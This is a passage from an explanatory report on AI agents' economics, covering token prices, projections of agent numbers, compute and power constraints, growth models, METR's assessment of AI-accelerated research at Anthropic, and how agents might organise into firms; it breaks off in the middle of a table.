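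Estimates of how fast prices are falling depend heavily on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year. After adjustment for quality, the fall was 0.73 log points, or about 52%, a year, which is still far short of 13-fold. The gap is probably because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that reached each score, while an index of posted prices includes many models that no careful buyer would choose. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the measured fall.

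Of these results, the one per task gives the most reason for caution in projecting the number of agents, because it suggests that users have used much of the efficiency gain for more thinking per task.

### More agents or better ones

A developer with twice the hardware can run twice as many agents, or the same number on a model that needs twice as much hardware per agent. So far developers have done some of both. Epoch AI notes that recent training methods make new tasks possible largely because models learn to make good use of longer outputs, while the cost of any existing ability falls quickly. The most capable agents therefore stay expensive, even though agents with the same abilities later become cheap.

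Prices give a rough idea of how many more tokens a company could generate by using a less capable model. In May 2026, a million output tokens cost $4 with Kimi K2.6 and $30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was margin and that Kimi sold at close to cost. If so, the computing behind a million GPT-5.5 tokens cost $15, and a company could generate almost four million tokens with Kimi for the same amount. But Kimi K2.6 was only about as capable as the best model of August 2025.

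Longer sessions also raise c, because their records take up more memory, and agents' sessions tend to be long. The average request on OpenRouter had about 6,000 input tokens, but a typical coding-agent request has about 25,000, and long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand.

### A projection for two years

Suppose 10 million agents run on frontier models today. Over two years, the hardware grows 3.4-fold a year, or 11.6-fold in all. The share of chips given to agents rises from 20% to 30% and utilization rises from 40% to 50%, which together multiply the number of agents by another 1.9. If c stays the same, the number of agents grows about 22-fold.

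The projection now needs an assumption about model size. In the first row of the table, developers learn to do today's work with a model a quarter of the size. In the second, the size stays the same, and in the third, customers insist on a frontier model that has become ten times as large. For simplicity, c is proportional to model size.

| Size of the model after two years | Agents, if hardware grows 3.4-fold a year | Agents, if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
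|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 867 million | 469 million |
| The same | 217 million | 117 million |
| Ten times today's | 22 million | 12 million |

The assumption about model size changes the result by a factor of 40, while the assumption about hardware changes it by a factor of less than 2. If the larger model's sessions also keep records so long that c doubles again, even the faster hardware trend yields only 11 million agents, barely more than at the start. Each agent would presumably be far more capable, so progress could be very rapid even if the number of agents barely grew.

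In practice, companies will run a mix of the models in these rows. A company might use 80% of its chips for the large model and 20% for the small one. Under the faster trend, that would give 17 million strong agents and 173 million weaker ones.

### Memory, packaging, power and money

The growth of C depends on several industries expanding together. High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from three manufacturers, and Taiwan's TSMC joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. AI companies can still get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but manufacturers have to build new plants to supply them with more memory and packaging, because hardly any of the current supply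 goes to anyone else.

Packaging capacity and the memory market are growing quickly, but more slowly than computing power has. Using the midpoint of each published range, TSMC's packaging capacity was about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023. It grew 2.6-fold to 37,500 by the end of 2024, then 1.9-fold to 70,000 by the end of 2025. The memory market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Better designs make up the difference, since each wafer and each dollar of memory now supports more computing.

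Power grows more slowly than computing because chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If AI data centers draw 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State, and computing power grows 7-fold in two years while efficiency doubles, they will need about 105 gigawatts. Utilities would have to connect another 75 gigawatts in that time, two and a half times New York's peak demand. Where they can't, chips sit unused in warehouses and add nothing to N. There, a forecaster should measure C in megawatts and use the number of agents per megawatt, the main result of Artificial Analysis's benchmark.

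The buildout could also run out of money. Investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, as Epoch AI noted. If new computing power is to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.32 times as much of it each year, investment has to grow 1.9-fold a year. After two years it would reach about $3.6 trillion, or around 3% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would therefore increasingly rely on borrowing, and lenders will want to know whether anyone will pay for the agents.

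### What "enough work" means

The amount of work for agents depends on their price. Halden Marine, the invented ship insurer, has 200 agent-hours a day of claims work, worth $50 an hour to the company. It also has 1,000 hours a day of checking cargo lists, worth $5 an hour, and 10,000 hours a day of rereading old policies for errors, worth 50 cents an hour.

| Price of an agent-hour | Hours bought a day | Daily spending | Daily value of the work |
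|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| $2 | 1,200 | $2,400 | $15,000 |
| $0.40 | 11,200 | $4,480 | $20,000 |

At a low enough price, Halden finds work for 56 times as many agents, but its spending and the value of the work each only a little more than double. With customers like Halden, every agent that the chips can run could have work and the chips' owners could still lose heavily. Whether agents will have work is therefore a separate question from whether the work will pay for the hardware.

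### The case for a shortage

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the supply of tokens with several proxies for demand. Supply for a model like Kimi K2.6 was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processed was growing about 10-fold a year, as was the research group Exponential View's estimate for all providers. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow 2.9-fold every year.

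Demand for tokens had not yet overtaken supply in most settings. Epoch AI estimated potential demand from software engineers by assuming that the roughly 47% of the world's 30 million engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including input, or about a million output tokens per person per day. These assumptions gave demand of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The latest Nvidia chips alone could supply 6 billion a second at request lengths typical of coding agents.

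The range of demand estimates is too wide to predict when a shortage would begin. Demand would overtake supply in under five months if it started at the top of the range, and in a little over three years if it started at the bottom. For sessions of 128,000 tokens, the estimated supply was 500 million tokens a second, and the higher demand estimate was already eight times that.

The proxies are weak in other ways, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. Nobody knows how many of the tokens came from small, cheap models. Price changes affected demand over the same period. Totals such as Google's very likely include text that agents reread, so they can rise steeply without a similar rise in work done. Apple's $300 is a maximum, not average use. A more efficient small model can also replace a large one, reducing demand for large models even as total use grows.

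Still, there was some direct evidence of scarcity. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. Compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which would be unlikely if they lacked customers. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. In the formula, users would respond to scarce C by reducing c.

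### The case for a glut

Li and Bye approached the question from revenue in October 2026. The leading developers' revenue had been growing about fivefold a year, and on that trend it will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They calculated that if 20% of the hardware shipped by that date served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 to 5.3 trillion a year, about three to five times that amount.

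Anyone can apply the same test to a projection:

1. Multiply the number of agents by the share that serve paying customers.
2. Multiply by the hours they work in a year and the price of an agent-hour.
3. Compare the result with revenue on its present trend and with what the likely customers could afford.

For example, 10 million agents that bill $10 an hour around the clock would bring in $876 billion a year. Annual revenue of $1 trillion would therefore support about 11 million paid agents at $10 an hour, or about 114 million at $1. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If their employers were the only buyers, revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion would require them to spend $26,000 to $53,000 a year on agents for each of these workers. Buyers in the rest of the world would cover part of that, but the expense would still be comparable to the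 employers' existing payroll.

The 20% share may not be conservative, although Li and Bye call it that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power. If each gave 44% of its computing power to inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, their inference would use 9% to 13% of the world total, including some for free users. Other companies sell inference too, so the true share was higher, but a forecaster could reasonably start from 10%. The hardware would then have to earn $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion, which is still above the trend.

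The assumption of current prices matters more. To sell the same amount of work for $1 trillion, developers would have to cut prices by 62% to 81%, which would take five to eight months at the rate of decline that Roodman and Bye measured. So lower prices could close the gap and keep every agent at work, though investors would earn much less than they had hoped. Revenue would depend on how much more work customers bought as prices fell. If the price of a unit of work falls 13-fold in a year while revenue grows fivefold, customers must be buying 65 times as much work at constant quality. But much of this revenue growth has probably come from new abilities at new prices, and customers like Halden would respond much less to a price cut alone.

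The two forecasts can be reconciled because Epoch AI's comparison in May concerned large models on chips installed by the end of 2025, while Li and Bye's concerned hardware that will exist two years later. Customers could be short of the best agents in 2026 and have a surplus of ordinary ones in 2027. The price of renting a chip would be an early sign of either. In a shortage, rents rise even for older chips, and developers ration access. In a surplus, rents fall faster than new chips improve, and companies postpone announced data centers.

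### What a copyable worker earns

In the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and the book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how far prices could fall. He wrote about brain emulations, computer simulations of particular people's brains that are detailed enough to do those people's jobs. His reasoning applies to any worker that an owner can copy at almost no cost.

Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour and runs five agents, so each agent costs 80 cents an hour, and customers pay $30 an hour for each agent. Anyone allowed to copy the model can rent another chip, start five more agents and make a profit of $29.20 an hour on each. As more people do this, the agents run out of work worth $30 an hour and compete for work worth $20, then $5. Copying stays profitable until the price falls to about 80 cents an hour, the cost of computing, however valuable the work was at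 the start.

Human wages usually do not fall this way because training more workers, such as lawyers, takes years. Hanson also pointed out that wages for copies could fall this low even if most people refused to have copies of themselves work at such pay, because copies of a few skilled people who accepted could fill the whole market. A single capable AI model that anyone may run would have the same effect. People who compete with agents for exactly the same work could not charge much more than the agents cost, unless customers care who does it.

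The argument assumes that chips are available at the cost of making them. In a shortage, the price of an agent-hour still equals its computing cost, but that cost rises. If each of the five agents on a chip does work worth $10 an hour and chips are scarce, employers will bid up to $50 an hour for a chip that its owner could profitably rent out for $4. The agents' earnings then go to the chip's owner. This can last until manufacturers catch up with demand, which takes years for memory and packaging.

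The price can also stay high because few companies can sell a comparable agent. Only the developer of a closed model can start more copies of it, and it will do so only as long as this raises total profit. The guessed margin of 50% on OpenAI's GPT models, compared with almost none on Kimi K2.6, fits this pattern. So does the finding that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. The length of this period depends on the field. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

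The agents might never be built without some margin. If a model costs $1 billion to train and every agent-hour sells for exactly what the chip costs, the developer never recovers the billion. Hanson's price is therefore a floor. Competition pushes the price of older models toward it, while developers try to earn back their training costs on newer ones. Investors can push the price below the floor for a time by covering a company's losses.

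A projection therefore needs at least two prices. Agents that many companies can offer should cost little more than the computing they use, and their number will depend on how much low-value work customers have. The best agents will be fewer and more expensive, and their price will depend on how far ahead their developer is and how scarce chips are.

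## Estimating how much faster the economy would grow

To estimate growth from the number of agents, a forecaster needs a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor, capital (equipment and buildings) and technology. Choosing a formula means assuming how well agents can replace people, and that choice affects the growth estimate more than any error in counting chips.

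### Adding agents to the workforce

A standard production function is

output = technology × capital⁰·³⁵ × labor⁰·⁶⁵

Forecasters include agents by adding them to the people in the labor term and weighting each agent by how much work it does compared with a person. *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) describes RAND's model of a Tool World and an Agent World, in which this weight ranges from 1 to 10. An agent with a weight of 10 works around the clock and gets about twice as much done per hour as a person.

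If agents double the labor supply while capital stays fixed, output rises by a factor of only 2⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 1.57, or 57%, because twice as many workers share the same equipment and buildings. This adds about 4.6% a year to growth if it is spread over ten years, or 25% a year if it is spread over two. As a rule of thumb, labor has to grow by 50% a year for output to grow by 30% a year if capital and technology don't change.

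Agents have little effect while people greatly outnumber them. Suppose a country has 100 million workers and 10 million agents, each agent is as productive as a person, and the number of agents grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI projected for capacity.

| Year | Agents | People and agents | Growth of output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 110 million | |
| 1 | 34 million | 134 million | 14% |
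| 2 | 116 million | 216 million | 36% |
| 3 | 393 million | 493 million | 71% |

Growth becomes explosive in the second year even though agents multiply no faster than before. The table is based on the assumptions that agents can take over any job, including roofing and nursing, and that someone pays for all the chips they need.

### Letting output buy more chips

In a full growth model, the money for chips comes out of the economy's own output. Sytsma's version has four steps:

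1. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware.
2. The price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level.
3. The hardware runs agents, in proportion to its quantity at first and faster than that after a takeoff date between 2026 and 2030.
4. The agents work in production and research, which raises output and therefore the next year's spending on hardware.

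In today's economy, investment in machines eventually brings less and less, because there are only so many people to operate them. If agents can operate them, an economy can double its output by doubling its chips and its other capital. Growth then settles at

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

An economy that reinvests 30% of its output, produces $1 of output a year per dollar of capital and loses 10% of its capital to wear each year grows by 20% a year. If it produced $1.50 per dollar of capital, it would grow by 35% a year. That exceeds the 30% threshold for explosive growth, although the growth rate stays constant.

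For growth to keep accelerating, output per dollar of capital has to keep rising, and research by agents could cause that. Suppose each doubling of software quality lets a company run twice as many agent researchers on the same chips, but also makes further progress 1.6 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next ones take 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on, and infinitely many doublings would take only five years. Limits on chips, electricity or physics would interfere before then. If each doubling made further progress 2.5 times as hard, each would take 25% longer than the last, and the acceleration would never start.

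Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes between a permanent increase in the growth rate, such as the Industrial Revolution brought, a growth rate that rises forever, and, at the most extreme, infinite output in finite time, often called a singularity. Published projections use "explosive" for all three, so a reader has to check which one the author means.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a condition for growth to accelerate in an economy with many research sectors. Progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

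### Work that agents cannot do

So far the formulas have treated agents and people as interchangeable. At Halden Marine, agents might draft a thousand damage reports a day, but each report needs a surveyor who has looked at the hull. Economists call two kinds of work complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. If X is the work that agents can do and Z is the rest, a simple formula for complements is

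Y = 2 ÷ (1/X + 1/Z)

X and Z both start at 1, so output Y is also 1. The table shows how Y changes as X alone increases, and compares this with Y = √(X × Z), a formula in which X can replace Z more easily.

| X | Output if X and Z are complements | Output if X replaces Z more easily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

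With complements, even an unlimited number of agents only doubles output. More generally, the limit is 1 divided by the share of the work that agents can't do, measured by its cost at the start. AI that could do four fifths of all work would raise output at most fivefold. Growth would average 17% a year if the economy took ten years to reach that limit, or 38% a year if it took five, and would then stop.

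The same arithmetic applies within a single job. If a programmer spends half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, then reducing coding time to zero would at most double the amount of code they produce. This example comes from the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR.

The economist Charles Jones and several co-authors have developed the objection into what they call the weak-links argument. An economy's output depends heavily on the essential tasks it performs worst, so making the other tasks almost free adds little. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to research in 2019. In Sytsma's summary, they found that AI could sharply increase innovation, but that the need for people at some stages might still cap growth.

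History gives the argument some support. The world's computing power grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, according to figures cited in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), but economic growth in rich countries did not rise sharply. However, the computers of 2007 could do only a narrow set of tasks, so this is weaker evidence about machines that can do most tasks.

The usual reply is that developers will automate the remaining tasks too, because doing so would be very profitable. In the formula for complements, the share of income going to the other work, Z, rises from half at the start to 91% when X reaches 10. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

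If the limit is 1 divided by the share of work left to people, raising it by 30% a year requires automating 23% of the remaining work each year. If people who lose their tasks move into the remaining work, automating 12% a year is enough, because more people then do that work. Automation would have to continue at these rates year after year, even though the remaining tasks are probably the hardest ones, or those that customers or the law reserve for people.

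*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the same race within AI research. It separates how much research a unit of computing can do from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In its model, that share approaches 100% but never reaches it. A forecaster who assumes full automation on a given date therefore leaves out the tasks AI still can't do, and the weak-links argument depends on those tasks.

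### Growth and wages when computing can do everything

Restrepo's model assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it gets enough computing power, which the weak-links argument disputes. It also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without bound. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while the economy grows. His possible examples include hospitality, crafts and judicial work.

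AI therefore eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If a fixed number of people did any of it alone, that work would limit everything else, and moving some computing power to it would raise output. Supplementary work may stay with people permanently.

From then on, people and computers no longer multiply each other's output. Their contributions add up:

output = value produced per unit of computing × (computing power + people's work measured in computing) + supplementary work by people

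As computing power expands, the other terms become negligible, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If some of the computing power is used for science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 2 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year.

Restrepo concludes that AGI does not necessarily lead to a growth explosion, because that would take an explosion of computing power. But he takes the growth of computing power as given. In the investment loop, output pays for chips, so computing power grows faster and faster if science keeps raising what each chip produces and the economy reinvests a constant share of its output. His result therefore narrows the dispute to how quickly an economy can build and power more chips. Even without an explosion, growth can be very fast, since output would grow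 by 30% a year if computing power did.

As in Hanson's argument, workers in this economy earn the value of the computing power needed to replace them. An accountant earns 80 cents an hour if an agent can do the same job for that amount. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would use AI.

Restrepo also shows that total wages are at least as high as before AGI. The accountant's 80 cents buys more than it did then, because food and housing now also cost little more than the computing power needed to produce them. To prove this, he imagines that a small, representative group of workers leaves to live without AI. They could produce as much per person as everyone did before AGI, so in a competitive economy those who stay must earn at least that much on average.

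This reassurance covers only total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain. The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the group without AI has to compete for it with a far richer economy. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land would still rise when added together, but wages alone could fall, which would hurt people who own no land. Trammell and Korinek leave open whether wages would rise or fall, since that depends partly on how much natural resources matter.

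Labor's share of income falls toward zero in any case, because it can't exceed people's share of all work, measured in computing power. When computers can do nine times as much work as everyone alive, people earn at most 10% of total income.

If computing power is the scarce input, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If chips are plentiful and developers are still looking for methods, wages move in jumps. People with a skill that AI still lacks may earn very high pay for a few years, until a new model can do their last remaining task and their pay suddenly drops.

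### Dividing research among many agents

The software example assumed that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. One way to represent this is to raise their number, N, to a power below 1. If effective effort is N⁰·⁵, 100 times as many researchers provide 10 times the effort, and a million times as many provide 1,000 times the effort.

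Software progress can slow down instead of speeding up if each additional researcher contributes less than the last. If doubling the number of researchers adds only 41% to effective effort while progress becomes 1.6 times as hard, each doubling of software quality takes 13% longer than the one before. If every additional researcher counted in full, it would take 20% less time. Sytsma assumes that they do, which favors fast growth.

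Even a formula such as N⁰·⁵ allows progress of any speed if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He adds a quantity called parallelization technology to the standard model, meaning anything that helps people or agents divide research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once.

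Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agent researchers and could use up to 10,000 with its current methods for organizing research. The number of agents grows tenfold each year, while better methods double the number it can use. After one year, the laboratory has 10,000 agents and can use them all. After three years, it has a million but can use only 80,000. From then on, adding agents does nothing, and progress depends on the methods for organizing them.

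Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard model's prediction holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without continuous acceleration.

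He expects a large one-time gain when agents replace human researchers, because copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example if each agent gets better at choosing what to investigate. Hardly anyone has measured the ceiling, which matters most to projections like those in earlier sections, where the gain comes from the number of agents.

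### What the models predict

In RAND's main estimate, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster a year than Tool World between 2025 and 2045. Tool World already includes AI that assists people, so this difference doesn't measure AI's full effect on growth.

| RAND scenario | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

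Compared with a world without AI, the gain in growth is 4.0 percentage points. Sytsma also reports that Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. Twenty years of growth at the mean rates would make it only 2.1 times as large, and at the median rates 1.7 times. The average is pulled up by a few of the 1,000 simulations in which output ends up several orders of magnitude higher, so the median is the better guide to a typical run.

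The average is modest for a model with no bottleneck tasks, in which agents replace people perfectly, partly because many simulations have few agents. The number of agents that a unit of computing can run varies by a factor of 1,000 between simulations, and it explains more of the difference in growth than any other input. The share of output spent on computing hardware also has a large effect on growth.

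Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model connects computing, automation and growth in a similar loop. It calculates how much would be worth investing, given the future gains from automation, instead of fixing the share of output that goes to chips. This tends to produce much more investment and faster growth than RAND's assumptions do.

Growth is even faster in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. Those six years don't include the time needed to fully automate software research.

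Small changes in assumptions about AI research greatly change these results. *TasteVal* (2026) measured research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running, in AI systems and human experts. It found that AI systems' taste doubles with every 4.6-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. An existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, had used about 8 points in one of its settings. When that number was replaced with 4.6, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%.

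Most of these models also share a semi-endogenous theory of growth, in which ideas get harder to find, so only a growing research effort can sustain growth. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* questions how well the evidence supports this theory. A growing research effort could instead spread over a growing number of products, while each product improves at the same rate as before. In that case, millions of agent researchers might bring more variety and less acceleration than the models predict, and the models' agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on the same theory.

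### Evidence from AI research itself

The best direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about released and unreleased models. Over 11 weeks, METR also studied computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

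The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

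Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The key question is whether the acceleration will compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better models do more research work, more research work adds up to more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He revised his view of the first link upward by a lot but his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

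The finding does count against the strictest bottleneck views. Suppose research work and experiments combine like X and Z in the formula for complements. If AI assistance alone raised the pace 1.8-fold, research work would have had to increase ninefold. That is possible, but it seems more likely that experiments have so far limited the pace less than the formula implies.

METR's finding is much weaker evidence about the whole economy. Many of METR's tasks have clear answers, unlike much paid work. The finding also concerns how fast models improve, not how much anyone produces with them. If faster research takes X from 10 to 100 in one year instead of two, output in the table of complements still rises only from 1.82 to 1.98, or 9%. Explosive growth from better models also requires automating the other work and building the chips.

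### Telling an explosive path from a bounded one

Pay for work that agents can't do is one of the most useful signs of which path the economy is on. If bottlenecks persist, that work should take a rising share of income, and its pay should stay high for many years. On the explosive path, its pay may also rise steeply, but it then falls as agents take over one occupation after another. A forecaster should therefore track how long the high pay lasts and compare the share of remaining work automated each year with the 12% to 23% calculated above.

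Within AI research, the best evidence of a self-sustaining software loop would be progress that keeps accelerating while computing power stays constant. If progress speeds up only when companies add chips, the loop is too weak to run by itself. Public models are a poor guide to the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump where the internal ones show a sustained acceleration.

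Trammell proposes an experiment on the limits of parallel research. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work. If better coordination tools quickly raised that size, that would point toward the explosive path. The period is fixed because over a longer one the problem also gets harder, which would be difficult to separate from the effect of duplication.

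The investment loop shows up in revenue and construction. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic makes up a growing share of the total. A better test of the loop is whether agents shorten the time it takes to build chip plants and power stations, because slow construction would keep computing power on a bounded path.

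GDP growth may be slow to show whether an economy resembles Agent World or Tool World. In most of RAND's simulations, a gap between the two opens within 10 to 15 years, but not necessarily in the first few. Spending on data centers also raises GDP whether or not the agents running in them do anything useful. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. That understatement could reach 2 points by 2028, more than half the difference in growth between RAND's two worlds.

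## Judging whether agents would work in giant firms or trade in markets

Most growth models add up the work of all agents regardless of who employs them. That is harmless if twelve agents produce as much in twelve companies as they do in one. If they produce more in one company, the same chips support a larger economy, and a few companies may run most of it. If they produce less, agents will do better in small firms that trade with one another.

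### Coase's question

A manager decides who does what inside a company, while people in a market respond to prices. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase described these as alternative ways of coordinating production and asked why firms exist if prices can direct everything.

Coase answered that using markets has costs. A buyer has to find suppliers, learn their prices, agree on terms and check the result. Economists now call these transaction costs, though Coase called them "marketing costs", as Essential Scholars (2023) notes. An employer avoids many of them by hiring people once and then telling them what to do.

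One giant firm doesn't produce everything because coordinating people inside a firm also costs something, and that cost rises as the firm grows. Managers of a larger firm know less about each activity. So a firm expands until coordinating one more activity inside would cost as much as buying it outside.

Suppose Halden Marine, the invented ship insurer, pays $60 in transaction costs for every job it buys from another company. If it does a job itself, it saves the $60 but has to coordinate the work, which costs more with each kind of work it takes on. The first kind costs $3 a job to coordinate, the second $6, and so on. The twentieth costs $60, so Halden does 20 kinds of work itself and buys the rest. Agents could lower both the $60 and the $3, and whether firms grow or shrink depends on which falls by the larger percentage.

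### How large a firm of agents would get

The most complete model of coordination inside firms of agents comes from three researchers at Google DeepMind. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, which is how well an agent does its tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others as the group grows. In their main example,

output per agent = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y ÷ (1 + m)

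Here m is the number of agents in the firm, who may be people or AI, L is their competence, and y is their coordination. The term with e is the gain from dividing the work more finely. It rises quickly at first, reaching 92% of its maximum in a firm of 20. The term (1 + m)^y is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and the division by 1 + m represents attention spread over more colleagues.

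Doubling competence doubles output per agent at every size, so it doesn't change which size is best. Coordination does. When a firm adds an agent, the finer division of work raises output per agent by a proportion of 1.75/(1 + m)², while the extra coordination lowers it by (1 − y)/(1 + m). Output per agent peaks where the two are equal:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − y) − 1

| Coordination, y | Best size | Output per agent at that size, if L = 1 | Loss per agent in a firm ten times that size |
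|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.58 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 1% |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.75 | None |
| Above 1 | No limit | Rises without bound | None |

The last column shows that being at the best size matters less as coordination improves. With coordination at 0.99, a firm with 1,740 agents produces only about 1% less per agent than a firm with 174. Almost any other advantage of size, such as a discount on chips, would outweigh that loss. Large firms could therefore appear well before coordination reaches 1.

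Imas and colleagues call AI with coordination above 1 "supercooperative". A larger firm of such agents always produces more per agent than a smaller one, but the advantage can grow slowly with size. If coordination is 1.05, a firm with 33 million agents would produce about 1.7 times as much per agent as one with 1,000. The larger firm could therefore undercut the smaller one, but a customer might still pay more for a better product or a nearby supplier.

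### Four kinds of AI in an economy of fourteen people

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. The product needs both skills, so the model calculates competence with the formula for complements used earlier for bottlenecks. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has an average skill of 5 in each task, so its competence is 5.

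The authors call this gain mosaic intelligence. An AI with a skill of 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4. It would be more competent than any one person in this economy but less competent than a team of them. Copies of it can't close the gap by forming a team, since they all have the same weaknesses.

The coordinators have a skill of 1 at both tasks, but their coordination is 0.97, while everyone else's is 0.75. Adding one coordinator to a team of six raises the team's average coordination to 0.78 and the best team size from six to seven. Measured in units of the cost of running one AI copy, a coordinator earns 2.41 in such a team, compared with 0.70 working alone. Anyone who stays out of production gets the equivalent of 0.25 from whatever they do instead.

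Firms can sell in a large market, where buyers would pay 0.30 per unit for as much as these fourteen people could make, or in a small one, where buyers want at most 200 units. Imas and colleagues then add four kinds of AI.

| AI | Skill at both tasks | Coordination | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Two human teams of 7 | Nobody serves it |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | AI firms of about 7, some with human specialists, and a human team | AI firms of about 7 |
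| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | AI firms of about 7, some with a human coordinator | Two human teams of 6, and a little AI production |
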